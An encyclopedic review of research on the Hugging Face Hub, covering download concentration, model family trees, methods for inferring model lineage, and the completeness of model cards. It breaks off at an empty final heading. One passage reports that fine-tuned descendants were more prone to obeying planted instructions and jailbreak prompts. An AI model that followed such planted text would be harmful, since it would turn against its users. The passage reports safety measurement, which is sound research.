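# Academic studies of the Hugging Face Hub: model lineage, documentation, licensing and use

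## What is on the Hugging Face Hub, and how much of it is used?

The Hugging Face Hub is a public website where companies, universities and individuals share artificial-intelligence models, datasets for training them, and small applications that run them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, trace it to 2019, when it was used to distribute two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. It has since become the main channel for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Since about 2022, researchers have used the site's records to study which models people use, which models were built from others, what the documentation contains, and whether copies keep the original license terms.

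Each model or dataset has its own repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. A model's repository typically holds the weights, a configuration file and a README page called the model card (for a dataset, the dataset card). Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, compare this arrangement to NPM and PyPI, the registries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. A model card begins with a metadata header, which has short machine-readable fields for the license, the task, the training datasets and the base model (the model this one builds on). The Hub relies on uploaders to fill in most of these fields, and they often leave them blank. Of the 1,922,385 models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% have a base model listed.

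The metadata can record four ways of deriving one model from another, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, list as follows:

- Fine-tune: someone trains the base model further on new data, which changes its weights.
- Adapter: someone trains only a small set of extra weights, which work on top of an unchanged base model.
- Quantization: someone stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory.
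- Merge: someone combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Researchers study the whole Hub by taking a snapshot. They use a script to list every public model and fetch its metadata through the Hub's public API, then work from a dated copy of the results. Chen and colleagues did this on 25 June 2025 and got 1,817,398 models. A snapshot contains only the models that are public that day, and the set changes constantly. In the spring of 2025, the same team counted an average of 27,311 additions and 6,190 deletions a week. A snapshot also records each model's card as it reads that day, which may differ from what a user saw two years earlier.

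The Hub grows so fast that a count without a date is of little use. Longpre and colleagues worked with 1.88 million models in August 2025. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's summer 2026 report from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, reported that the number of models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, reported that the Hub had reached one million datasets and 1.5 million applications by the end of November.

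*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) sorts 2,942,466 models by year of creation. Of these, 100,576 date from 2022, 1,145,805 from 2025 and 632,358 from the part of 2026 that the snapshot covers. The snapshot therefore contains 2.31 million models created before 2026, about 120,000 fewer than the Hub had at the start of that year. Deletions at roughly the 2025 rate would explain the gap.

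### Counting downloads

The public interface gives a model's downloads for the past 30 days. A longer history requires the company's own logs, which Longpre and colleagues had because four of the nine authors (Irene Solaiman, Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee) work at Hugging Face. Their weekly records run from June 2020 to August 2025. They released the data, but outsiders cannot recreate it, and the accompanying live dashboard uses the coarser public counts and gives slightly different results.

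Raw download counts include a great deal of machine traffic, so the study cleans them in steps. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. The study then drops every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, since few people beyond the developer are likely to use such a model. This leaves 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads. The other 55% of models (just over a million) account for the remaining 2.4%. The paper reports 2.2 billion downloads in total, so these models averaged about fifty lifetime downloads each.

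Old models also distort download counts. vLLM, a program for serving language models, automatically downloads the small model OPT-125M as part of its software tests, although hardly anyone uses that model otherwise. When measuring trends, Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This also excludes real use of older models, such as by a search service that has relied on the same text encoder since 2020. The filter is least reliable for the early years because Hugging Face did not record creation times before 2022. The version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* submitted to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* repeats the analysis with other limits. A six-month window shows the same pattern more strongly, while with no limit BERT and other old models take up much of the later years' downloads.

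To measure concentration the authors borrow two indices from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads give an HHI of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A single developer with all the downloads gives 1, and many developers with equal shares give nearly 0. Because the shares are squared, the largest ones make up most of the total. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two participants' downloads, over all possible pairs, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all participants are equal and approaches 1 when one has everything. Adding a million unused models would leave the HHI unchanged but push the Gini coefficient toward 1, so the cut-off at 200 downloads matters a good deal for the Gini coefficient and hardly at all for the HHI.

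Both indices fell and then rose. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. The paper puts the HHI in 2021 at around 0.3 for nations and 0.6 for developers, but these figures must be swapped. The index can never exceed the largest single share, and no developer had 60% of downloads, while the United States had more than that among nations. Concentration dropped after the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that thousands of amateurs adapted to their own styles. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20% of downloads to more than 50%. The indices rose again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, together had 14% of the latest year's downloads.

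Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those uploaded by the group lmstudio-community drew the most downloads (16.4%), ahead of DeepSeek's (9.6%), although the group had trained no base model of its own. Like comfy (5.4%) and mlx-community (2.6%), it quantizes other people's models or converts the files to run in a particular program or on a particular machine. Growth in model size creates demand for this work. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters (individual weights) in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 to 406 million. In a sample of the most popular models, quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

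Because of intermediaries, which developers count as successful also depends on how downloads are credited. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues credit a download to the original developer. They trace the model back through its recorded parents, taking the first when several are listed, until the record ends. If an intermediary has not named the base model and their own annotation has not supplied it, the intermediary keeps the credit.

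Downloads are only a rough sign of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while a student's script can download another every morning without anyone using it. The journal submission is more explicit about this than the preprint. It replaces "market power" with "usage share" in most places and states that downloads do not measure deployment, revenue or calls to a running model.

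### Figures that do not agree

University groups and Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, have published other figures for shares of downloads. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) gives the most extreme figure.

| Source | Models counted | Share of the Hub | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 with 200 or more downloads | 45% | 97.6% |
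| Longpre and colleagues | 2,875 from the weekly top 200 | 0.15% | 49.6% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | "top 200" | 0.01% | 49.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 566,022 with a declared relation | 31% | 88% |
| 华尔街见闻, on the summer 2026 report | about 44,000 | 1.5% | 99.2% |
| Kahana and colleagues | about 30 | 0.0015% | 95% |

The 49.6% figure covers 2,875 models. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and because many models appeared in more than one week, the lists contain 2,875 different models. The spring report gives the same percentage for "the top 200 most downloaded models". The four Hugging Face staff who co-wrote the original study also wrote the report, so this looks like a mistake in restating the result. The all-time top 200 are almost certainly among the 2,875, in which case their share must be smaller.

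Kahana and colleagues write that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads, which would be thirty models on a Hub of two million. Longpre and colleagues' all-time ranking shows much lower concentration. Its top ten models have about 16% of downloads and the tenth has 0.8%, so the next twenty could add at most another 16%, giving thirty models about a third at most. Kahana and colleagues appear to use raw monthly counts, which are more lopsided, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. They may have printed a fraction as a percentage, in which case the true value would be 0.15%, or about 3,000 models. That is far easier to believe, but it is a guess, so the published number is best left unused.

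Chen and colleagues find that 88% of downloads go to models with a relation, meaning models that name a base model or that another model names as its base. The 49,648 base models, under 3% of the Hub, draw 82% of downloads, and the more than half a million derived models draw about 15%. (Some models are both base and derived, so the shares overlap.) Popular models attract derivatives, which is enough to count them as having a relation, so the 88% figure is sound but does not show that declaring a base model brings downloads. The counts probably cover 30 days, the period that the public interface shows.

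The summer 2026 figures are harder to square with the rest. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, against 55% in Longpre and colleagues' data a year earlier. Many new uploads with few downloads would raise that share, but they cannot explain the whole difference. The 2026 figures leave about 426,000 models with at least 200 downloads, half of the 851,000 that had already passed 200 by August 2025, and a lifetime count does not go down. Unless the Hub lost hundreds of thousands of those models in between, the two reports define a download differently.

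Estimates of national download shares also differ. Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 to China, while the figure in the spring report is 41% for "the past year". Most of the gap may come from using different denominators. In the earlier study, unaffiliated users and international online groups account for 57.6% of downloads, and excluding them raises China's share to 40%.

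### Are the neglected models worse?

Heavy concentration would be harmless if users had already found the best models. Kahana and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested this on 2,026 models from four families (Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Models within a family cost about the same to run, so they should differ only in ability. The researchers call a model a "hidden gem" if it is outside the top 1% of its family by downloads (the popular models), is in the top 1% by score on the task, and scores strictly higher than every popular model.

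They found such models in every family and on every task. The most striking case among the newer families is Llama-3.1-8B, where the popular version got 83.2% of grade-school math problems right and a rarely downloaded fine-tune got 96.0%. In the older Mistral family, the scores on the same problems were 40.6% and 80.7%. Across all five tasks, which also cover coding, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, the gains were 14.0 points for Mistral, 3.4 for Llama, and 1.6 and 0.8 for the two Qwen families.

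Some of these gains may be luck, because the same 500 questions per task were used both to pick the winner and to measure its lead. On 500 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 85% will typically score within 1.6 points of it. The best of six hundred equally good models would score about three times that, or five points, above its true accuracy. The two math gains are far larger than this, but Qwen's overall gains are not far above the two or three points that luck alone could produce on 2,500 questions. These are upper estimates, because all the models answered the same questions and most fine-tunes were weaker to begin with. Each model was also run with and without its system prompt (its standing instructions), and the better score was kept for each task, which slightly inflates every model's results, including those of the official versions. Testing the winners on a second, unused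 set of questions would settle how much of their lead is luck.

It is harder to rule out that some models were trained on the test questions. The math benchmark, GSM8K, came out in 2021, and a model trained on its questions or close copies of them will score well without being better at arithmetic in general. In the Mistral and Llama families, the gains are much larger on math than on anything else. That pattern could come from a good math-specialized model or from one trained on the test questions, and the comparison uses only scores, so it cannot distinguish the two.

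In the same experiment, a model drawn at random from those tested scored 11 to 18 points below the best official version of its family. Many others would not download or run, so they were left out of the comparison. The sampling also made little-used models look better, because for each family it included the 300 most popular fine-tunes and only 100 random ones, and the same numbers of adapters. Choosing the official release without looking further is therefore sensible, even though a better model usually exists.

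The better models are hard to find. Kahana and colleagues checked the model cards of the 24 winners, one for each of six scores in four families. Nineteen cards had no performance figures and three had figures only for unrelated tasks, so a searcher would find nothing relevant on over 90% of them. One of the two exceptions is the card for the Llama math model, an official fine-tune by the chip maker Nvidia. It reports results on the same benchmark that the study used.

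## How are models descended from one another, and can the record be trusted?

Researchers build family trees of models from the base-model field. For example, in the dataset that accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), the entry for the Qwen model QwQ-32B lists Qwen2.5-32B as its base and "finetune" as the relation. Drawing an arrow from parent to child for every model with a listed base produces a set of trees, each starting from a root, which is a model with no recorded parent.

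*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the tree for IBM's language model granite-3.1 as an example. The tree has 147 models in five generations. Eighteen of them, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, list IBM's model as their parent. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

A merged model has at least two parents, so merges rejoin branches that had separated and turn the family tree into a graph. In the June 2025 snapshot of Chen and colleagues, the model with the most parents, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, lists 65. A quantized copy of it also lists 65, although a quantized file comes from a single model. Whoever made the copy probably copied the list from the merge's model card.

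Studies differ in how they treat merged models, which have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues exclude merges when they compare relatives, and keep only the first-listed parent when they measure tree depth. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) also keeps one parent per merge, because a merge would otherwise appear once for each parent and inflate the number of lines of descent. Chen and colleagues keep every parent.

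### Do relatives look alike?

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata and cards of 1.86 million models in the summer of 2025 and treated the metadata text as a kind of DNA. They turn each model's text into a list of numbers, one per term. Each number is the count of that term, scaled up if few other models use it. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

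The similarity score is 1 when two texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share no terms. The comparison covers only fine-tunes, which gives 191,072 parent-child pairs.

Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. Surprisingly, siblings (models with the same parent) were also more alike than parent and child. Random changes would make siblings less alike than that. If each child altered a random tenth of its parent's terms, it would share 90% of them with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that models change quickly and in a consistent direction.

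Some of this may come from how the Hub writes metadata. A fine-tune has a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks, which makes them look more alike whatever else their uploaders changed. The paper does not mention removing this tag. Five other versions of the measure, three of them applied to the model cards, show the same general pattern, but automatically written cards usually name the base model too. Large families also dominate the average, because a parent with ten children contributes 45 pairs of siblings and one with 10,000 contributes about 50 million.

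Laufer and colleagues study the direction of change one trait at a time. For any two values of a trait, such as the tasks "translation" and "text generation", they count how often a parent has one and its child the other, and draw an arrow in the more common direction. They then search for the order of all the values that agrees with as many arrows as possible. Tasks differ in 23% of parent-child pairs, and 95% of those changes follow the best order, which runs from filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification. The paper's benchmark for random change, about 50%, is too low because an order chosen to fit the data would exceed it even with random arrows, but such an order would not come near 95%. The same method shows licenses drifting from restrictive terms to permissive ones.

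Base models often list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, usually including English. The counting rule exaggerates this shift toward English because it counts each language a child drops as a change into every language the child lists. If a parent lists English and nine other languages and its child lists only English, the rule counts nine changes toward English, even though the parent already listed it. There is no comparable shift toward Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese models.

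These results all compare models' descriptions, not their weights or behavior. A fine-tune whose card lists only English may handle French as well as its parent does. Declared relatives do perform alike, at least on benchmarks. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted which benchmark questions a model would answer correctly. Across 2,934 models, using the declared parents and children raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points.

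### Chains, families and deletions

Chen and colleagues report 540,838 declared relations, of which 79.0% are fine-tunes (including adapters), 18.6% quantizations and 2.4% merges. This figure actually counts derived models. Each of the 12,799 merges has at least two parents, so the number of relations must be at least 12,799 higher.

A family, in their study, is a root with all its descendants. There are 25,184 families, and 80.2% of them have five models or fewer. The five largest at the end of their 17 weekly snapshots were these:

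| Root model | Models on 12 March 2025 | Models on 2 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (image generator) | 22,725 | 32,796 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,535 | 32,560 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,653 | 30,621 |
| gemma-2b | 23,896 | 23,885 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,919 | 13,875 |

Three of the five families had almost stopped growing, so a large family may only show that people were building on its root model a year earlier. Different sizes of the same release also count as separate families. Grouping by company gives larger totals. Constellation Research quotes figures from Hugging Face's 2026 report of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's.

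Deleting a base model can break the recorded path from its descendants back to their origin. Of the roughly 6,000 models that disappeared each week, about 127 were base models, and their removal left 528 descendants untraceable. At that rate, about 27,000 models a year would lose their recorded ancestry, or 5% of all models that declare any. The loss affects an adapter more than a full fine-tune, because an adapter cannot run without the base model's weights.

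Chen and colleagues also trace chains, which are paths from a root to a model that nobody has built on. They find 1,008,871 chains with an average length of six steps. The longest has 40 and runs from Cohere's Command R to a model called command-r-1-layer. Command R has 40 layers, so someone probably removed one layer at a time. The Hub records each of these steps as a fine-tune because it has no label for removing layers.

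Merges are the most common operation in 48.5% of chains, although they produced only 2.4% of derived models. A small graph shows how this can happen:

- Two people fine-tune a base model R, giving F1 and F2. One path leads from R to each.
- Someone merges F1 and F2 twice with different settings, giving M1 and M2. Two paths lead to each, one through F1 and one through F2.
- Someone merges M1 and M2 twice, giving N1 and N2. Four paths lead to each.

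Every further round doubles the number of paths. After ten rounds there are 20 merges, and 2,048 chains end at the last two. If 2,048 other people each fine-tune R once and nobody builds on the results, that adds 2,048 one-step chains. Merges are then about 1% of the derived models (20 of 2,070), but they dominate half of the chains. The 48.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people merge models, and the same multiplication inflates the average chain length.

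### Why does one study count three million relations?

*Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports 3.02 million lineage relations for July 2025, 5.6 times the figure that Chen and colleagues give for June. The difference in snapshots does not explain the gap, because the dataset Cebrian used, from Laufer and colleagues, has only about 2% more models than the June snapshot. Merges cannot explain it either, since each would need about 190 additional parents and no model in the June snapshot lists more than 65.

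The total of 3.02 million cannot be the number of derivations. Cebrian does not say how it was reached, and the paper's results use far fewer relations, such as 22,928 fine-tunes of text-generation models. This is a guess, but the total may include the same relation several times, for instance once under the parent, once under the child and again for each tag that records it.

Other totals differ because they cover different things. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) reports 462,524 relations, but its graph is limited to language models and includes datasets as well.

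### How accurate is the record?

Chen and colleagues checked the base-model field by hand for 378 models drawn at random from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two reviewers compared each entry with developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge. Of the entries, 177 named a base model, and 172 of those were correct. The other 201 named none, although 79 of those models were derived from another model.

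Precision is the share of declared relations that are right, and recall is the share of real relations that someone declared:

precision = 172 / 177 = 97.2%

recall = 172 / (172 + 79) = 172 / 251 = 68.5%

A base-model entry on a popular text model is thus very likely to be correct, but a blank entry is only weak evidence that a model has no base model. For example, Google's gemma-2b-it is a version of gemma-2b that follows instructions, yet it has no link to gemma-2b. Some errors occur because the available labels don't cover every case. The account mlx-community converted Qwen3-0.6B to another file format and labeled the result a fine-tune because there is no label for a conversion.

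With 251 derived models in the sample, the recall figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. It is also probably too high, because the reviewers could identify an undeclared parent only from documents or their own experience. Nobody has done the same check on the little-used models that make up most of the Hub.

Missing parent records can change a study's conclusions. Cebrian found that about 60% of models that handle both images and text have no recorded parent, and treats them as founders of new lines, but warns that gaps in the record may inflate the number. If the uploaders of these models declared parents as rarely as those in the sample did, about 58% of the models would actually have a parent, rather than the recorded 40%, and only 42% would be founders.

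### Do descendants inherit faults?

A model family tree is useful for safety if faults in the root model show up in its descendants. Chen and colleagues tested parent and child models for three faults: making up content when summarizing news articles, complying with prompts designed to get around safety training, and following instructions planted in the text they are processing.

The study compared 75 pairs of models, each a parent and a child fine-tuned from it. In the 16 pairs made with adapters or similar methods, the child behaved almost exactly like its parent. In the 19 made with full supervised training, most children hallucinated less, but they showed no consistent change on safety prompts and were clearly more likely to obey planted instructions. The remaining 40 pairs, made with other or unclear methods, changed in the same directions, but less. These are models that people happened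 to publish, trained on different data for different purposes, so the training method may not have caused the difference.

The four quantization groups each had a base model and versions at 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions were mostly close to the original. At 2 bits, made-up content increased, especially in the two smallest models, but attacks were often less successful. The paper's introduction states that attacks bypass the safety training of 2-bit versions more easily, but its detailed results contradict this. One possible reason for the lower success rate is that a badly degraded model cannot follow any instruction well, including a malicious one, which would not make it safer in any useful sense.

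Merges were the least predictable. In eight groups, the merged model was seldom close to the average of its parents and usually resembled either the best or the worst of them. Testing only one parent therefore reveals little about the merged model. Eight groups are too few to show how often a merge resembles its worst parent.

### Recovering lineage without the uploader

If a third of derived models declare nothing, researchers need some other way to find their parents. The weights are the obvious place to look. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that the distance between two models' weights closely follows the number of steps between them in the family tree, with a correlation of 0.99 in a tree of 21 models. Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. For that they use kurtosis, a measure of how many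 extreme values a layer's weights contain:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the mean weight in its layer, and E denotes an average. Kurtosis rises while a model learns from broad data and falls when someone fine-tunes it for a narrow purpose, so in a fine-tuning pair the parent normally has higher kurtosis.

The method then scores each possible arrow from one model to another by the distance between their weights, plus a penalty if kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. An algorithm finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which gives every model except the root one incoming arrow, with no loops and the lowest possible total score. The user must know whether each model had broad or narrow training, since further broad training reverses the change in kurtosis. Because no model can have more than one parent in the tree, the ancestry of a merged model is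 always wrong or incomplete.

Some models are available only through an online service that keeps the weights private. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use only the probability that a model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training examples, and the model's own children keep most of the increase. A child should therefore beat its true parent on exactly one task, the one that separates them. Their method TRACE-Edge scores every candidate parent this way:

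score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

It then selects the tree with the highest total score. A second method, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model beats the root, then searches for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

The test used 25 small trees of seven or nine models, which the team had made itself from three base models and seven tasks. The figures are the share of models that got the right parent:

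| Method | With training examples | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similarity of outputs, root given | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Naming the root as every model's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Outsiders will rarely have the training examples, so the right-hand column shows the realistic case. The advantage over plain output similarity is small there. On the trees built from an 8-billion-parameter model, TRACE-Edge did worse than naming the root every time.

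The scoring rule can also pick a model's grandparent over its true parent. Suppose a parent gained 0.8 on math and its child then gained 0.3 on translation. The child scores 0.3 against its parent but 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 against its grandparent, so the rule picks the grandparent. Ogawa and colleagues report that gains were far larger on math than on other tasks, which may be why TRACE-Edge trails TRACE-Set when training examples are available. Both methods also exclude merges and assume that the user knows every task in the family's history and has every model in the tree. In the same experiment, weight distance correctly linked every parent and child but did not show which was the parent, so the weights are worth using when they are available.

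The first problem on the Hub is finding which models are related. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares models' weights after removing a pattern that training produces in any model of this type. On small test networks and GPT-2, this perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models. It also separated them from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs without using its weights. The score does not show which model descends from which. *Witness Overlap* (2026), which looks for the direction of descent within a known family, also reports on an earlier test that needs only the models' outputs. That test found 91.25% of 160 related pairs with 99.32% precision, which works out to one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking one model against all of the nearly 50,000 base models on the Hub would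 wrongly identify about twenty as parents.

Merges have had a method of their own since July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, start from the fact that most merging tools compute something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Their program reads the same sample positions from every model, about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of 15 gigabytes, and looks for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merge. Parents with a common base are nearly identical, which would make the answer unstable, so the program requires the shares to add up to one and works with differences from the base:

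y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Here y is the merge, x₀ the shared base, x₁ and x₂ the candidate parents, and β₁ and β₂ their shares.

The program's results were good, but they cover very few models. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published the parents' shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not classify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging tool had added a lot of noise. For a second merge, it closely reproduced proportions that varied from layer to layer. For ordinary descent, it ranked the right parent first for all 13 models in the scored test.

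The program cannot detect distillation, and it rejects merges that change the number of layers. The user must also supply the candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B off the list, the program assigned a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents.

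## What do model cards and dataset cards tell a user?

Comparing weights can reveal a model's parents, but users depend on the model card to learn what data its maker used, what the maker intended it for and where it fails. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a structured account of a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. A full card on the Hub has sections on training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. The dataset card template has five sections: a description, the data's structure, its creation, considerations for using it (social impact, biases and other limitations), and additional information such as the license.

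Some studies of model and dataset cards count how many repositories have a card, which is easy. Others check whether the cards' sections have any content, usually with a program that looks for keywords or headings. Few check whether the content is true, which takes far more work because someone has to compare it with other evidence.

### How many models have a card?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the Hub on 1 October 2022 had a card, or 42.8%. (The paper's main text gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts.) By the summer of 2025 the share had risen to 67.04%, according to Laufer and colleagues, who collected 1.25 million cards. The average card had also grown, from 191 words to about 436, though the two teams may not have counted words in the same way. The median in 2025 was 238 words, and the shortest card had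 11 characters.

Almost all models with recorded relatives have a card, but many models without recorded relatives don't. This is largely because the base-model field is in the card's header, so a model that declares a parent must have a card file, even if the file contains little else.

### Which sections have content?

Liang and colleagues searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that mark each section:

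| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the hundred most downloaded models, more than half had no evaluation section and about six in ten had nothing on limitations.

Software explains part of this pattern. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. People therefore wrote at most 97 of these sections, which appear in 0.3% of all cards. The training section is probably so common for a similar reason, since its most frequent topic is the settings of the training run, which the training program already has. A program cannot fill in a model's limitations as easily, because someone has to find them first.

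A filled-in section may still lack the information a user needs. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in each section by topic and found results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. They may have missed scores in tables because their method analyzes sentences.

Documentation for popular text models was not much better in 2025. In the sample of 378 that Chen and colleagues used to check base models, 82.8% had no performance figures and 28.3% had no license. Of the 311 models that work with a prompt template (the exact format in which a model expects its input), 33.8% did not provide one. At least one of five fields was missing or wrong for 96% of the sample, and at least three were for 45.5%.

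The paper also reports that 76.8% of the models that needed to name a training dataset did not. It counts 371 of the 378 models as needing one, even though it says that merged and quantized models often involve no new training data. The 371 probably include many quantized copies, since 177 models named a base model and only 41 had the fine-tune label. Among the 41 fine-tunes alone, the share was similar, with 30 (73%) naming no dataset.

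### Cards of derived models

Laufer and colleagues compared parent and child models that both have a card and found that the child's card is about 5,000 characters shorter on average, roughly half the length of its parent's. They conclude that documentation becomes sparser as models are derived from one another.

The averages suggest that the halving of card length from parent to child mostly reflects the contrast between well-known base models and the models built on them. It does not mean that cards halve again with every generation. If halving a card removes 5,000 characters, parents' cards average about 10,000 characters and children's about 5,000, while the average for all cards on the Hub is 3,576. Children's cards are therefore longer than average, and parents' cards are unusually long. A company's major release has a long card and may have thousands of children, and its card is counted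 in the parents' average once for each child.

A short card for a derived model can be enough if it links to the parent's card and explains what changed, but many do not seem to be written that way. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear only on fine-tunes and adapters, so training software probably adds them. The share of cards with automatically generated text may be higher, because this count misses any that lack these phrases.

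### Disclosure of training data

Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record, among other things, whether the makers of 2,875 heavily downloaded models had disclosed their training data. The figures are shares of downloads:

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
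| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because the paper lists only categories that changed significantly. The paper's text gives the fall as 79.3% to 39% and in one place describes it as a fall in models disclosing "any information" about their data, but the first row covers only models whose data is also available. Adding the second row gives a fall from 81.4% to 42.7%, which is nearly as steep.

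These shares could fall without any developer becoming more secretive. Text encoders such as BERT made up 76.8% of downloads before late 2022 and 32.8% by 2025. If less is disclosed about newer kinds of models, this shift in downloads alone would lower these shares. The study does not separate this effect from a change in developers' habits. Either way, someone who downloads a popular model today is much less likely to be able to inspect its training data.

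The same study found that 31.2% of downloads in 2025 were of models with no documented license, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022. The 2025 figure is close to the 28.3% in Chen and colleagues' sample, although that is a share of models rather than downloads.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, license and source code. The idea comes from the component lists that some companies keep for ordinary software. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated such lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool from the security organization OWASP, which reads a model's repository, fills in as many fields as it can and scores the result out of 100:

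| Part of the list | Points available | Average share earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic information on the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The average total was 54.31. The five parts add up to 57.0, but the tool takes off 5% when several important fields are missing. Much of this score is automatic, because every list has the required fields, such as a format name and a serial number, whatever the uploader wrote. No model scored below 46.6, so the average was less than eight points above the lowest score.

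Erfan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.888 between the model-card score and the total score, and conclude that the card is the main driver of completeness. But the card score is part of the total, carries the most points and varies the most, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points against 4.4 for the total. The scoring rule would therefore produce a strong correlation even if good cards had no connection with good documentation elsewhere.

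The tool evidently misses some sections of the cards. None of the 97,940 lists has an entry for intended use, ethical considerations or performance metrics. But in *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 18 popular cards for sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse and found such content in 12, including the card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, which has a section on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

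The tool may also overstate how much is documented by filling in default values. It gives a primary purpose for 99.99% of models, although only 44% of the derived models in Chen and colleagues' snapshot had a valid task label. It may do the same with descriptions, since nearly every list has one but only 211 have more than placeholder text.

The values between these extremes are more believable. Training datasets appear in 39.35% of the lists, training settings in 25.40%, technical limitations in 16.74% and safety risks in 9.76%. A license appears in 73.14%, and the 26.9% without one is in line with the other two studies. Models that document one thing also tend to document others. Among models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, 49.04% list technical limitations, compared with 7.16% of models with neither.

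### Is the content correct?

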